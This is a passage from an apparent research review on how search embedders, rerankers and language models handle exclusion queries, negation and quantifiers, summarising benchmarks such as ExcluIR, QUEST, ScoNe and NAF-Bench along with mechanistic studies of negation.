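Training data also mattered. The bi-encoder GTR scored 57.4% after training on HotpotQA and 68.3% after training on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Natural Questions is more diverse and contains more exclusions, but they give no count. The gap may also arise because HotpotQA trains a model to return both documents of a related pair, while ExcluIR requires it to leave one out.

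Handling negation in documents and handling exclusions in queries seem to be partly separate skills. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained four models on NevIR, only the cross-encoder MonoT5-base also improved on ExcluIR. It was also the only one to improve on NevIR when trained on ExcluIR. The researchers attribute this to its size and to the fact that it processes the query and document together. But Mistral-7B, which improved on neither dataset when trained on the other, also processes them together and has about 30 times as many parameters.

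### Newer embedding models

In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran the ExcluIR queries through four newer bi-encoders and recorded how often each document ranked in the top five of the full collection. They also had GPT-4o mini delete the exclusion from each query, without showing it the documents. The last column gives the results for these shortened queries.

| Model | Wanted document in top five | Unwanted document in top five | Unwanted document, exclusion deleted |
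|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 93.8% | 87.9% | 30.1% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 94.0% | 88.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 93.6% | 72.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 94.2% | 73.6% | 32.1% |

Asking a model to leave something out made the unwanted document two to three times as likely to appear, which is direct evidence that mentioning the excluded item pulls results towards it. Deleting the exclusion from the query lowered the share of wanted documents found by only about one percentage point. *E-SENS* bases a score penalty on the same idea.

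The top five can include an unwanted document even when the wanted one ranks first, so these figures can't be compared with the ranking scores from 2024. They matter most when a language model receives all five documents.

The last column also shows a weakness of ExcluIR. For about 70% of its queries, the unwanted document would not have reached the top five if the query hadn't mentioned it. One query asks for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport", an exclusion few people would think to add.

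For the exclusion questions in *BoolQuestions* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a broad question that two or three passages could each answer, then excluded what one of them covered. The exclusion therefore rules out a passage that would otherwise answer the question, as in "What causes upper abdomen pain but is unrelated to liver issues?" The collection has 2,409 questions with "and", "or" or "not", built on passages from MS MARCO and Natural Questions. GPT-4 also filtered the questions, and its judgements agreed with a human check on 28 of 32 samples.

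Fewer than half of the 698 "not" questions have both a wanted and an unwanted passage, and Kim and colleagues tested their four models on 323 that do. The unwanted passage was in the top five for 99% to 100% of these questions, and still for about 90% when the exclusion was deleted. Without the exclusion, these questions cover both passages, so a search engine has to act on the exclusion, not just ignore it. But the test collection had only 646 passages, and a top-five cut-off in such a small collection can't show whether a model ranked the wanted passage above the unwanted one.

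Kim and colleagues also mention NegConstraint, a 2025 test of negative constraints by Xu and colleagues, who pair it with a reranker that handles logical conditions explicitly.

### Requests for a whole set

Many exclusion queries have more than one right answer. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) combines Wikipedia categories using seven templates, such as A ∩ B (in both categories) and A \ B (in A but not B). People then reworded these combinations into 3,357 natural queries, such as "Indian sport films that are not about cricket". A system has to find up to 20 answers among 325,505 Wikipedia entities, using their text without the category labels. Film pages seldom include what the film is not about, so a model usually has to infer this from what the page leaves out.

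The best system in the original study used a bi-encoder to find 100 candidates and a cross-encoder to accept or reject each one. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.27 for a single category, 0.19 for A \ B and 0.09 for A ∩ B. Requiring two things seems harder than excluding one, though Malaviya and colleagues warn that the templates also differ in how many answers they have.

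Ignoring the exclusion accounts for only part of the errors. On A \ B queries, the excluded category contained 59% of the documents that the bi-encoder wrongly ranked above a correct answer and 38% of those that the cross-encoder wrongly accepted. When Malaviya and colleagues rechecked entities counted as wrongly accepted, they found that 29% were correct answers missing from Wikipedia's categories.

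In *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on QUEST and built a second test, LIMIT+, from 50,000 invented people and lists of what they like. One of its 700 queries is "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" The table gives the average share of correct answers in the top 100.

| Model | Type | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
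|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| SPLADE | Learned word weights | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Late interaction | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Bi-encoder | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Degenhart and colleagues conclude that the bi-encoders succeed on QUEST partly through topical associations, which don't help with arbitrary lists of likes. BM25 scores high on LIMIT+ even though it cannot process "not", because the measure does not penalise unwanted results. When a query asks for people who like Thin Mints but not the Rams, BM25 can return everyone who likes Thin Mints, including Rams fans, without lowering its score, as long as they all fit into the top 100.

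Degenhart and colleagues also gave rerankers short lists containing every correct answer and ten wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that graded each document from 0 to 4, ordered the lists close to perfectly, with an nDCG@5 of 0.89 on QUEST and 0.97 on LIMIT+. These lists were easier to rank than real search results because five of the ten wrong documents came from the bottom of BM25's results.

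MonoT5 scored 0.16 and 0.03, which Degenhart and colleagues attribute to a lack of capacity for queries with several conditions. But a QUEST query has about ten correct answers on average, so roughly half of each list was correct and a random order would have scored around 0.5. A model that merely ignored the exclusions would not score so far below chance. A fault in the set-up, such as a reversed score, is a more likely explanation.

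### Requests with "all" and "none"

Some requests apply a quantifier to the contents of each document, such as a request for "papers where all patients were adults" or for trials that used none of the drugs on a list. QUEST, LIMIT+ and BoolQuestions combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and ExcluIR covers only exclusions. None of these has a query type for "all", "most" or "none". Petcu and colleagues generated some quantifier items, but some of those are flawed. No retrieval collection appears to directly test requests like the one about adult patients.

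Results on exclusion apply better to some quantified queries than to others. "None of the listed drugs" means excluding the trials of each drug in turn, so it repeats the A \ B operation. For "all patients were adults", the system has to check inside every paper that P ⊆ D, where P is the set of patients in that paper and D is the set of adults. A study of adults and children also mentions "patients" and "adults", and a paper that qualifies may never use the word "all" and may say only that the patients were 21 to 64 years old. "Most patients were adults" is harder still, since it requires a count.

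Trial registries could supply the labels for such a test, because they record each trial's minimum and maximum ages. A trial with a minimum age of 18 satisfies "all", but one that admits people aged 12 to 60 may not.

### The wrong side of an argument

A request can also exclude one side of a debate. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, August 2026) tested queries that joined a claim to an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting". Each of the 71 claims had about four arguments in favour and four against. The stance error is the share of the top R results that address the claim but take the wrong side, where R is the number of arguments that fit the request. A system that always found the right topic but ignored the side would have an error of about 50%.

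Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a stance error of 39.7% on the 71 claims and 33.5% on 750 claims from another dataset. The instruction had little influence. Deleting its stance word changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Adding a reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, lowered the average error on the 71 claims only to 38.5%, the net result of two larger changes.

| Request | Embedding model alone | With reranker |
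|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments | 36.3% | 30.5% |
| Attacking arguments | 43.0% | 46.5% |

If a system returned the same arguments for both requests, every argument would be right for one and wrong for the other, and the two error rates would add up to about 100%. They added up to 79% before reranking and 77% after, so the reranker followed the instruction barely better than the embedding model did. It mostly moved supporting arguments up, whichever side the query specified.

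Rerankers helped far more on NevIR, where bge-reranker-v2-m3 raised pairwise accuracy from 10.8% to 43.4%. Pairwise scoring exaggerates the difference. If a model nearly always gets at least one query in a pair right, those figures correspond to about 55% and 72% accuracy on individual queries. That gain is still much larger than the roughly one point for stance.

A poor first search can't explain the difference, because fewer than 1% of the embedding model's results were on the wrong topic and the reranker had relevant arguments from both sides. Sparacino and colleagues then retrained the embedding model until its stance error was 2%. When the same reranker reordered those results, the error rose to 35.3%, so the reranker was moving arguments with the correct stance down.

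The wording of the documents is a better explanation. The two paragraphs in a NevIR pair are almost identical, so few differences could make a reranker rank one above the other. Opposing arguments in the stance data had an average word overlap of only 0.09. A reranker may rank one higher because it repeats more of the claim's words, and a single verb in the instruction may not outweigh that. The ExcluIR results fit this explanation, because the documents in its pairs also differ widely and cross-encoders gained little there.

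Training may also matter, because a reranker trained to reward any document about a claim would not learn to penalise the wrong side. The strong results of GPT-OSS-120B on QUEST suggest that reading query and document together is not the obstacle, although that was a different task and a much larger model. Sparacino and colleagues tested only one reranker, so their result may not hold for others. They also generated opposing arguments with a word overlap of 0.59 for training. If the reranker did much better on those pairs, differences in wording would be the main cause.

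### How often people exclude things

None of these collections shows how common exclusion queries are, since their makers generated the queries. The *BoolQuestions* team used GPT-4 partly because search companies restrict access to their query logs. Malaviya and colleagues say that queries that combine sets are rare in existing collections, and van den Elsen and colleagues describe the negation in MS MARCO's real search queries as minimal. By contrast, they cite a range of 9% to 32% for the share of sentences with a negation in collections of English text. The comparison is rough, because search queries are usually shorter than sentences and many negations don't exclude anything.

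People may avoid exclusions because search engines handle them badly. Someone who typed "flowers besides tulips" and got tulips may type only "flowers" the next time. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that skipping a few tulip pages takes less effort than typing the exclusion. Either way, query logs would understate how often people want to exclude something. If bad results are the cause, people should type exclusions more often once a search engine starts to handle them well.

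The rarity of exclusions in queries also affects training. When nearly everyone who types "tulips" wants tulips, a model that always treats a named thing as wanted is nearly always right. Models trained on such queries will keep failing on exclusions, which gives people another reason to avoid writing them.

Degenhart and colleagues expect queries with several conditions to become more frequent as people use AI systems for in-depth research and software agents rewrite requests into logical steps, but they don't measure this growth. Returning results that a query excluded may do more harm when an agent passes every result to a language model, because the agent can't skip the unwanted ones as a person would.

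## Negation in inference models and large language models

A language model that reads search results can still apply the query's exclusions when the search has returned documents that should have been excluded. Many rerankers and automatic judges are language models too. Research on how models reason with negation began with NLI classifiers. These did well on standard tests partly by using negation words as clues to the answer.

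### Negation as a clue to the label

An NLI model is supposed to compare the hypothesis with the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a classifier can often find the right label from clues in the hypothesis alone. It did so for about two thirds of the pairs in SNLI and more than half of those in MultiNLI, two large collections with three labels each.

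The clues come from how people wrote the hypotheses. Someone who has to contradict "A boy in a large pool" can simply write "Nobody is in a pool", an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). In the data analysed there, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label contradiction. The 2018 study measured such links with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w and a label c occur together with how often they would by chance:

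PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

If a third of all pairs are contradictions and a word occurs only in contradictions, the fraction is 3, the highest value for that label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were all strong signs of contradiction. A model that learns this shortcut will also answer "contradiction" when the premise is "The pool is empty" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the pool", although the premise entails the hypothesis. But negation words account for only part of the two thirds, because even the most indicative words were not very frequent.

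The shortcut could also weaken the NLI filter that Li and colleagues applied to their edited sentences, because a model that relies on the shortcut would approve almost any sentence with an added "not". The filter seems not to have suffered from this, since their annotators confirmed nearly all the changes in meaning.

### Negation that decides the answer

A model can also score well while ignoring negation. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) examined eight test collections for six tasks. All but one contained either almost no negation or only 31% to 54% as much as general-purpose text. Most of the negations were also unimportant, meaning the right answer would be the same without them. In QQP, a collection of question pairs to be classified as duplicates or not, 97% were unimportant. If a tenth of such a collection contained a negation, a model that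 ignored every one would lose at most 0.3% of the total score. The language model RoBERTa scored 21% lower on the few important negations in QQP.

Researchers therefore built tests from sentence pairs in which the negation decides the label. NegNLI has 4,500 such pairs. MoNLI uses the fact that negation reverses some entailments. "Ann owns a poodle" entails "Ann owns a dog", but "Ann does not own a poodle" does not entail "Ann does not own a dog", because she may own another breed. The entailment holds in the other direction. Neither negated sentence contradicts the other, so a model that predicts contradiction whenever a sentence contains "not" gives the wrong label.

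A model could pass MoNLI by reversing its answer whenever it detects a "not". *ScoNe* (2023) rules out this shortcut by turning each of 1,202 negated examples into six versions, with up to two negations that may or may not affect the inference. For instance, the negation in "Ann, who does not smoke, owns a poodle" does not affect the entailment. The table shows how two simple rules would perform, assuming that two negations in scope cancel out.

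| Negations | Does the label change? | Ignoring negation | Reversing once per negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Right | Right |
| One, out of scope | No | Right | Wrong |
| One, in scope | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Two, both out of scope | No | Right | Right |
| Two, one in scope | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two, both in scope | No | Right | Right |

Each rule gets four of the six versions right, so a model that ignores negation completely can average 67% on this test. The language models tested in 2023 failed to learn the scope of negation from examples in the prompt. The test is still in use, and Tan and Blanco list it among their 2026 benchmarks, with 6,012 training and 1,200 test items.

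*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) introduced NaN-NLI, a smaller test of negations that cover only part of a sentence. For example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off" does not deny that they pulled it off. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports results on NegNLI, MoNLI and NaN-NLI for GPT-3 and other language models of its time, all now obsolete. Most scores were low, and larger models scored barely higher than small ones and sometimes lower, even when the prompt warned that the task required reasoning about negation.

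### Repeating the answer under "not"

Current models can still give the same answer to a question and its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks on facts, invented worlds and images. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" A language model then filtered out faulty items, leaving 105,048 pairs.

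The main measure is the share of questions for which a model gave the same answer with and without the negation, such as "Madrid" both times. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the negation. The table gives this share for five of the eight models, with separate figures for two of the benchmarks. The questions in PopQA are about real facts, while those in SynthWorlds are about invented people, so a model has to find the SynthWorlds answers in the text it receives.

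| Model | PopQA | SynthWorlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 57.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 65.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.6% | 75.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 68.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 67.8% | 71.1% |

Llama's average covers only the four text benchmarks, because Llama can't process images. On those four alone, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 45% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in about 58%. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave another answer of the right kind, such as a different city.

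Repetition was more common when a model had been more confident in its original answer. Someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to name a city that isn't, so this result suggests that models don't use the answer they know to decide what to exclude. But part of the trend may arise because a model that is unsure of its answer can change it after any small rewording. A control with a harmless added word, like those in the one-word experiments, would show how much of the change is due to negation.

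Models also tended to default to one answer for each type of negated question. If that answer is "Paris" for capitals, it is correct when the model is asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when it is asked for one that is not the capital of France. Under negation, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53% of the time when the original answer was not its default, and 34% of the time when it was.

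These questions are strange because hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and almost any answer except Madrid would be correct. A model that answers "Madrid" may have treated the "not" as a typing error, as a person might. Yoon and colleagues told the model that filtered the questions not to reject any for being unusual or for having many valid answers. Three of the researchers checked a sample for grammar and meaning, but that doesn't show how people would answer the questions. Some items in another benchmark, RippleEdits, are unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Writers usually deny something that a reader might otherwise believe, so his actual occupation is a natural continuation even though it makes the sentence false.

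The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often models misread negation in ordinary use, but they show that models often give the same answer to a short question with or without a "not". The SynthWorlds figures are the most relevant to systems that answer from documents, and are among the worst. However, they come from fewer than 500 test questions, many of them convoluted, such as "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?"

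### Rules with one certified answer

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes in a September 2026 test where the negation was much harder to reason about but the task was explicit. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) introduced NAF-Bench, which tests negation as failure, the convention that "not p" holds when p cannot be proved. For example, a traveller who finds no 10:15 train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one.

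Logicians have defined several versions of this convention, which can disagree when rules form a loop. In one example, a is true if b is true, b is true if c is not, c is true if d is not, and d is true if b is not. If b is true, c must be false, so d must be true, but d can be true only if b is false. Assuming b is false also leads to a contradiction. No assignment of true and false is consistent, and the answer to "Is a true?" depends on the version.

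| Version | How it works | Is a true? |
|---|---|---|
| SLDNF | Search for a proof, and treat a failed search as "not" | The search never ends |
| Well-founded | Leave statements undefined if they depend on an unresolved loop | Undefined |
| Credulous | Accept what is true in at least one consistent assignment | No |
| Skeptical | Accept what is true in every consistent assignment | Yes |

The skeptical answer is "yes" because there is no consistent assignment in which a is false, just as "All students passed" is true of an empty class.

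Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, translated them into English and computed the right answers with logic software. Each prompt in the main test named one of the four versions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 prompts correctly. The older o4-mini scored 95%, and three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the version. When the same rules appeared in a different order, the open models changed their answers in more than half of the cases.

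Some of the open models' correct answers were accidental. On 30 rule sets with no consistent assignment, Llama3-8B answered the skeptical question correctly 25 times but the credulous question only twice. A model that follows the chain of rules without detecting the loop will answer "yes" to both questions, which is correct only for the skeptical one.

The perfect scores are compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues because the tasks differ. NAF-Bench defines "not", and every question has one right answer. Its statements have names like "x0", which don't suggest a familiar answer. The frontier models also wrote out their reasoning. The two studies suggest that Claude Sonnet 5 can apply negation precisely but doesn't always do so when a short question leaves its purpose unclear. NAF-Bench uses artificial rules of one fixed size, so its perfect scores do not guarantee the same accuracy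 on ordinary documents.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The form of a negation can matter as much as its logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that Savir will probably be there. The negated versions ask "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it not correct that…?", and the benchmark's correct answer to both is "No".

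Across all models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not". The gap was widest among some of the stronger models. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Scores so far below 50% suggest a different reading of the question rather than confusion. In English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" often invites the listener to agree, an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues also recognise. A model that reads it this way and judges the inference correctly 80% of the time will score 20%, because its correct judgements count as errors. Sonnet's share of "Yes" answers rose from 24% to 85% with the change in wording, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits less well with the results for "Is it not probable that…?", which can invite agreement in the same way but had an average accuracy of 56.5%,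 compared with 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?"

The averages also include many models that could barely do the task. Only nine of the 29 scored above 50% on both the questions with the answer "Yes" and those with the answer "No". Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever they could and counted only the first word of the answer, so the results reflect quick judgements.

### How the familiar answer returns

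In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures inside six open models with about 7 billion parameters. These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A typical prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its counterpart had "indeed" in place of "not". They used 648 such pairs, built from 162 questions, each phrased four ways.

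A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely to come next. Let Δ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model is correct on the negated prompt if

Δ(not) > 0

Zhou and colleagues also defined a weaker measure, sensitivity, which requires only that the negation moves the scores in the right direction:

Δ(not) > Δ(indeed)

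If Δ is −5 with "indeed" and −1 with "not", the negation has shifted the model's output, but the model still ranks "frog" above the alternative. The last column of the table shows accuracy on the negated prompts after an intervention described below.

| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
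| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models nearly always responded to the negation but chose the right word only about half the time. Their response alone is weak evidence that they processed "not", because "indeed" may itself have raised the score of "frog", but the intervention gives stronger evidence.

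Each of these models represents every token as a vector. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP step then transforms each vector separately. The last token's final vector determines the logits. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some attention steps in the later layers carried the association between "amphibian" and "frog" directly to the last token, regardless of the "not".

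To test this, they blocked the late attention steps from a chosen layer onwards, so that the current token could attend only to itself and to the first token, an uninformative start marker. The change is fairly mild, since the last token already directed 64% to 80% of its attention there. Accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points on the negated prompts and stayed close to normal on the "indeed" prompts. The late attention steps had therefore been favouring the wrong word.

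Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report results, so the gains look slightly larger than they would on new prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut doesn't explain every failure.

In copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its training, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then recovered and levelled off. This pattern suggests that the shortcut arises because the model learns early that "amphibian" goes with "frog" and only later learns to act on the "not".

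### Constructing an alternative or suppressing the original

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could suppress words related to amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable words directly. Zhou and colleagues found both in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, and concluded that construction plays the larger part. They traced the process in Llama-3.1 through several stages:

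1. Early attention steps copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of 32, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the phrase was negated.
2. Attention steps around layer 14 carry a combined representation to the last token. Blocking them sharply reduced accuracy, whereas blocking those around layer 17, where the shortcut operates, improved it.
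3. The output of these middle steps promotes words that fit the negation. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland".
4. Later MLP steps turn this into specific answers, such as "metal" for something that is not a gas at room temperature.

Zhou and colleagues converted a step's output directly into logits to see which words it promotes. A language model then checked the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers for words that fitted the negation, and found at least one for more than 80% of prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found words related to the original phrase for more than 30% of prompts. Some matches could be coincidental, since each prompt had 90 promoted words. The peak in matches at layer 14 is stronger evidence, because blocking attention also did the most damage there.

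Yoon and colleagues reached a different conclusion, mainly from Gemma 3 12B, which has been trained to follow instructions. They studied cases in which the model did change its answer. Information about "not" went first to words such as "the capital of" and from there to the last token. There it triggered three changes:

- Attention steps that had retrieved "Madrid" took in less information from "Spain".
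- Others took in more from "the capital of", which kept the answer within the category of cities.
- A small group of MLP neurons promoted a favourite city such as "Paris", largely regardless of which city the question excluded.

The same changes occurred when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but they were weaker. In one attention component, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons in a set of failures, and repetition fell from 100% to 59%. The intervention mostly lowered the probability of the original answer, so even the neurons that promote alternatives seem to act largely by suppressing it.

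The two studies disagree about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides a working negation mechanism. Yoon and colleagues blame the mechanism itself, which can be too weak or can promote the answer it should exclude. They didn't show that models retrieve the original answer more strongly when they fail, which would have helped explain the link with confidence.

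Differences between the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. A model can construct "solid" or "liquid" from "not a gas" because the phrase describes a category with familiar members. "Not the capital of Spain" doesn't describe such a category, so suppressing "Madrid" may be the only practical approach. In both studies the model registers the negation, but a stronger association outweighs it, much as the topic outweighs negation in a CLIP embedding.

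Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method that amplifies the model's own response to negation. The target logits are

target = original + β (negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the model's logits for the two versions of a question. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 on the original question and by 1 on the negated one. Negation has moved the difference by 3 in favour of "Paris". The method requires "Paris" to lead by as much as "Madrid" originally did, so β has to satisfy −4 + 3β = 4, which gives about 2.7. A more confident original answer calls for a larger correction.

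After training on PopQA, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 97% of negated PopQA questions, up from 58%, and in 85% of negated questions from the other five benchmarks, up from 47%. Its average score on general tests fell by only 0.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers worked about as well by this measure, but the model then relied on a few stock answers. In all the training questions, however, the negation applied to the requested answer, so a model could learn to change its answer whenever it detects a "not". These results don't rule that out, but a test like ScoNe, in which some negations are out of scope, could.

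### Rerankers, judges and readers

Many rerankers built on language models calculate relevance from the logits of "yes" and "no", so Zhou and colleagues' distinction between sensitivity and accuracy applies to them. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 3.0 for a document that answers the query and by 2.2 for a nearly identical document that states the opposite. The reranker puts them in the right order, but a judge that has to accept or reject each document would wrongly accept the second, because "yes" leads for both.

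A model that is highly sensitive to negation in one-line prompts may still rank longer texts poorly. RankLlama, a reranker of similar size to Zhou and colleagues' models, did poorly on NevIR. Zhou and colleagues' intervention hasn't been tested on rerankers, whose extra training may have changed what the late layers do.

A model that repeats its answers under negation can still judge simpler questions well. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether two answers were the same, and it agreed with the majority of three people in 98% of cases. When it decided whether a negation applied to a whole question, agreement fell to 85%. The three people were unanimous on only 77% of those questions, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. A judge's accuracy therefore needs checking separately for each kind of question. The results of Hasan and colleagues also suggest asking a judge "Is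 this claim incorrect?" rather than "Is this claim not correct?"

When a model answers from retrieved documents, it matters whether the negation is in the user's request or in the documents. In Yoon and colleagues' questions, the request contains the "not", and even strong models often failed to act on it. In NAF-Bench, the supplied text contains the negations, as the nickel paragraphs do, and the two frontier models handled them without error while writing out their reasoning. Writing out reasoning takes time, so it is more practical for one final answer than for scoring a hundred candidates.

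## Quantifiers in inference models and large language models

Adding "not" to a sentence usually reverses its meaning, but replacing one quantifier with another has less predictable effects. The new sentence may follow from the old one, contradict it or do neither. Sometimes the correct label also depends on how the makers of a test interpret the quantifiers.

### One premise, five hypotheses

Suppose the premise is "All students passed", and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one of five quantifiers. The table gives the right label under three sets of assumptions. In the first column, the class may have no students, as modern logic allows. In the second and third, it has at least one. In the third, "some" and "most" also mean "not all", as they often do in conversation.

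| Hypothesis | Class may be empty | At least one student | "Some" and "most" mean "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students passed | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Most students passed | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| Some students passed | neutral | entailment | contradiction |
| Few students passed | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| No students passed | neutral | contradiction | contradiction |

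In an empty class, "All students passed" and "No students passed" are both true, so in the first column neither contradicts the other. "Few" here means fewer than half, so "Few students passed" is false both when everyone passed and when the class is empty.

The label for "some" is different in every column, so any answer a model gives to that pair is right on some reading. A premise with "most" rules out an empty class, because it can only be true if there are students. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) gives the example that "Most students passed" entails "Some students passed" but not the other way round. Whether "Most students passed" contradicts "All students passed" or leaves it open still depends on the reading.

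### Does "some" mean "not all"?

Linguists call the step from "some" to "not all" a scalar implicature. Listeners who hear "some of the students passed" conclude that some failed, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would normally have said "all". This conclusion isn't part of the literal meaning, since the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. According to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), people reliably draw this inference from "some", but they often draw a weaker one from "warm" to "not hot".

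In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how written reasoning affects the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or". They gave 40 open models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning, or with more and less of it. Reasoning made 30 of the 40 models more literal about "some", about "or" (which can suggest "not both"), or about both. In Qwen3-32B, the share of "not all" readings fell by 51 percentage points. In GPT-5 it fell by 21 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, but in DeepSeek-V4-Pro it rose by 9.

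To see when the reading changed, Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer. The model chose "not all" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. It often made the inference early on and then dropped it, so a low final figure doesn't mean that a model can't make the inference.

The wording of the question also matters. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "not all" 21 points more often in a yes/no format but 5 points less often in a three-way choice. The three-way version asked whether "not all" follows from the sentence, which invites a more literal answer than the yes/no question about the speaker's beliefs.

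An accuracy score with a single answer key doesn't show which reading of "some" a model chose. The model loses points for understanding the word as most listeners do if the key is literal, and for reading it strictly if the key is conversational. Kou and colleagues recommend reporting the model's reading alongside its accuracy.

### Does "all" require at least one?

The empty class causes a similar problem in syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "All horned animals are mammals, all unicorns are horned animals, so some unicorns are mammals." Traditional logic accepts this because it takes "all unicorns" to imply that there are unicorns. Modern logic rejects it, and accepts only 15 of the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts.

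Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, generated 9,600 syllogisms in these 24 forms, in English and Chinese, and scored several generations of models by both standards. The table shows results for English syllogisms about things that exist.

| Model | Traditional score | Modern score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 82.4% |
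| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 63.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100.0% |

Zang and colleagues describe a shift from traditional to modern logic as models advance. GPT-5 clearly fits the modern end of this shift, because it had to accept 15 forms and reject nine to score 100% by modern standards. It is unclear whether less advanced models applied traditional logic, because every syllogism in the test is valid by traditional standards. A model that always answers "valid" therefore scores 100% by those standards and 62.5% (15/24) by modern ones, which are exactly Qwen3-0.6B's scores. GPT-4o may have been applying traditional logic, or it may just have tended to answer "valid".

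Gemini 3 Pro's scores almost swapped when the syllogisms were about things that don't exist, to 98.4% on the traditional measure and 64.0% on the modern one. This is surprising, because empty classes are the reason modern logic rejects the nine forms, and the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the classes were empty. The model may have treated a premise about unicorns as an instruction to assume that they exist.

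Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's modern score from 69.6% to 97.7% but lowered the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 98.5% to 86.1%. Together with the results on "some", this suggests that reasoning often moves models towards the logician's reading of both words. A test with a traditional answer key would mark some of the resulting answers wrong.

### Three kinds of mistake

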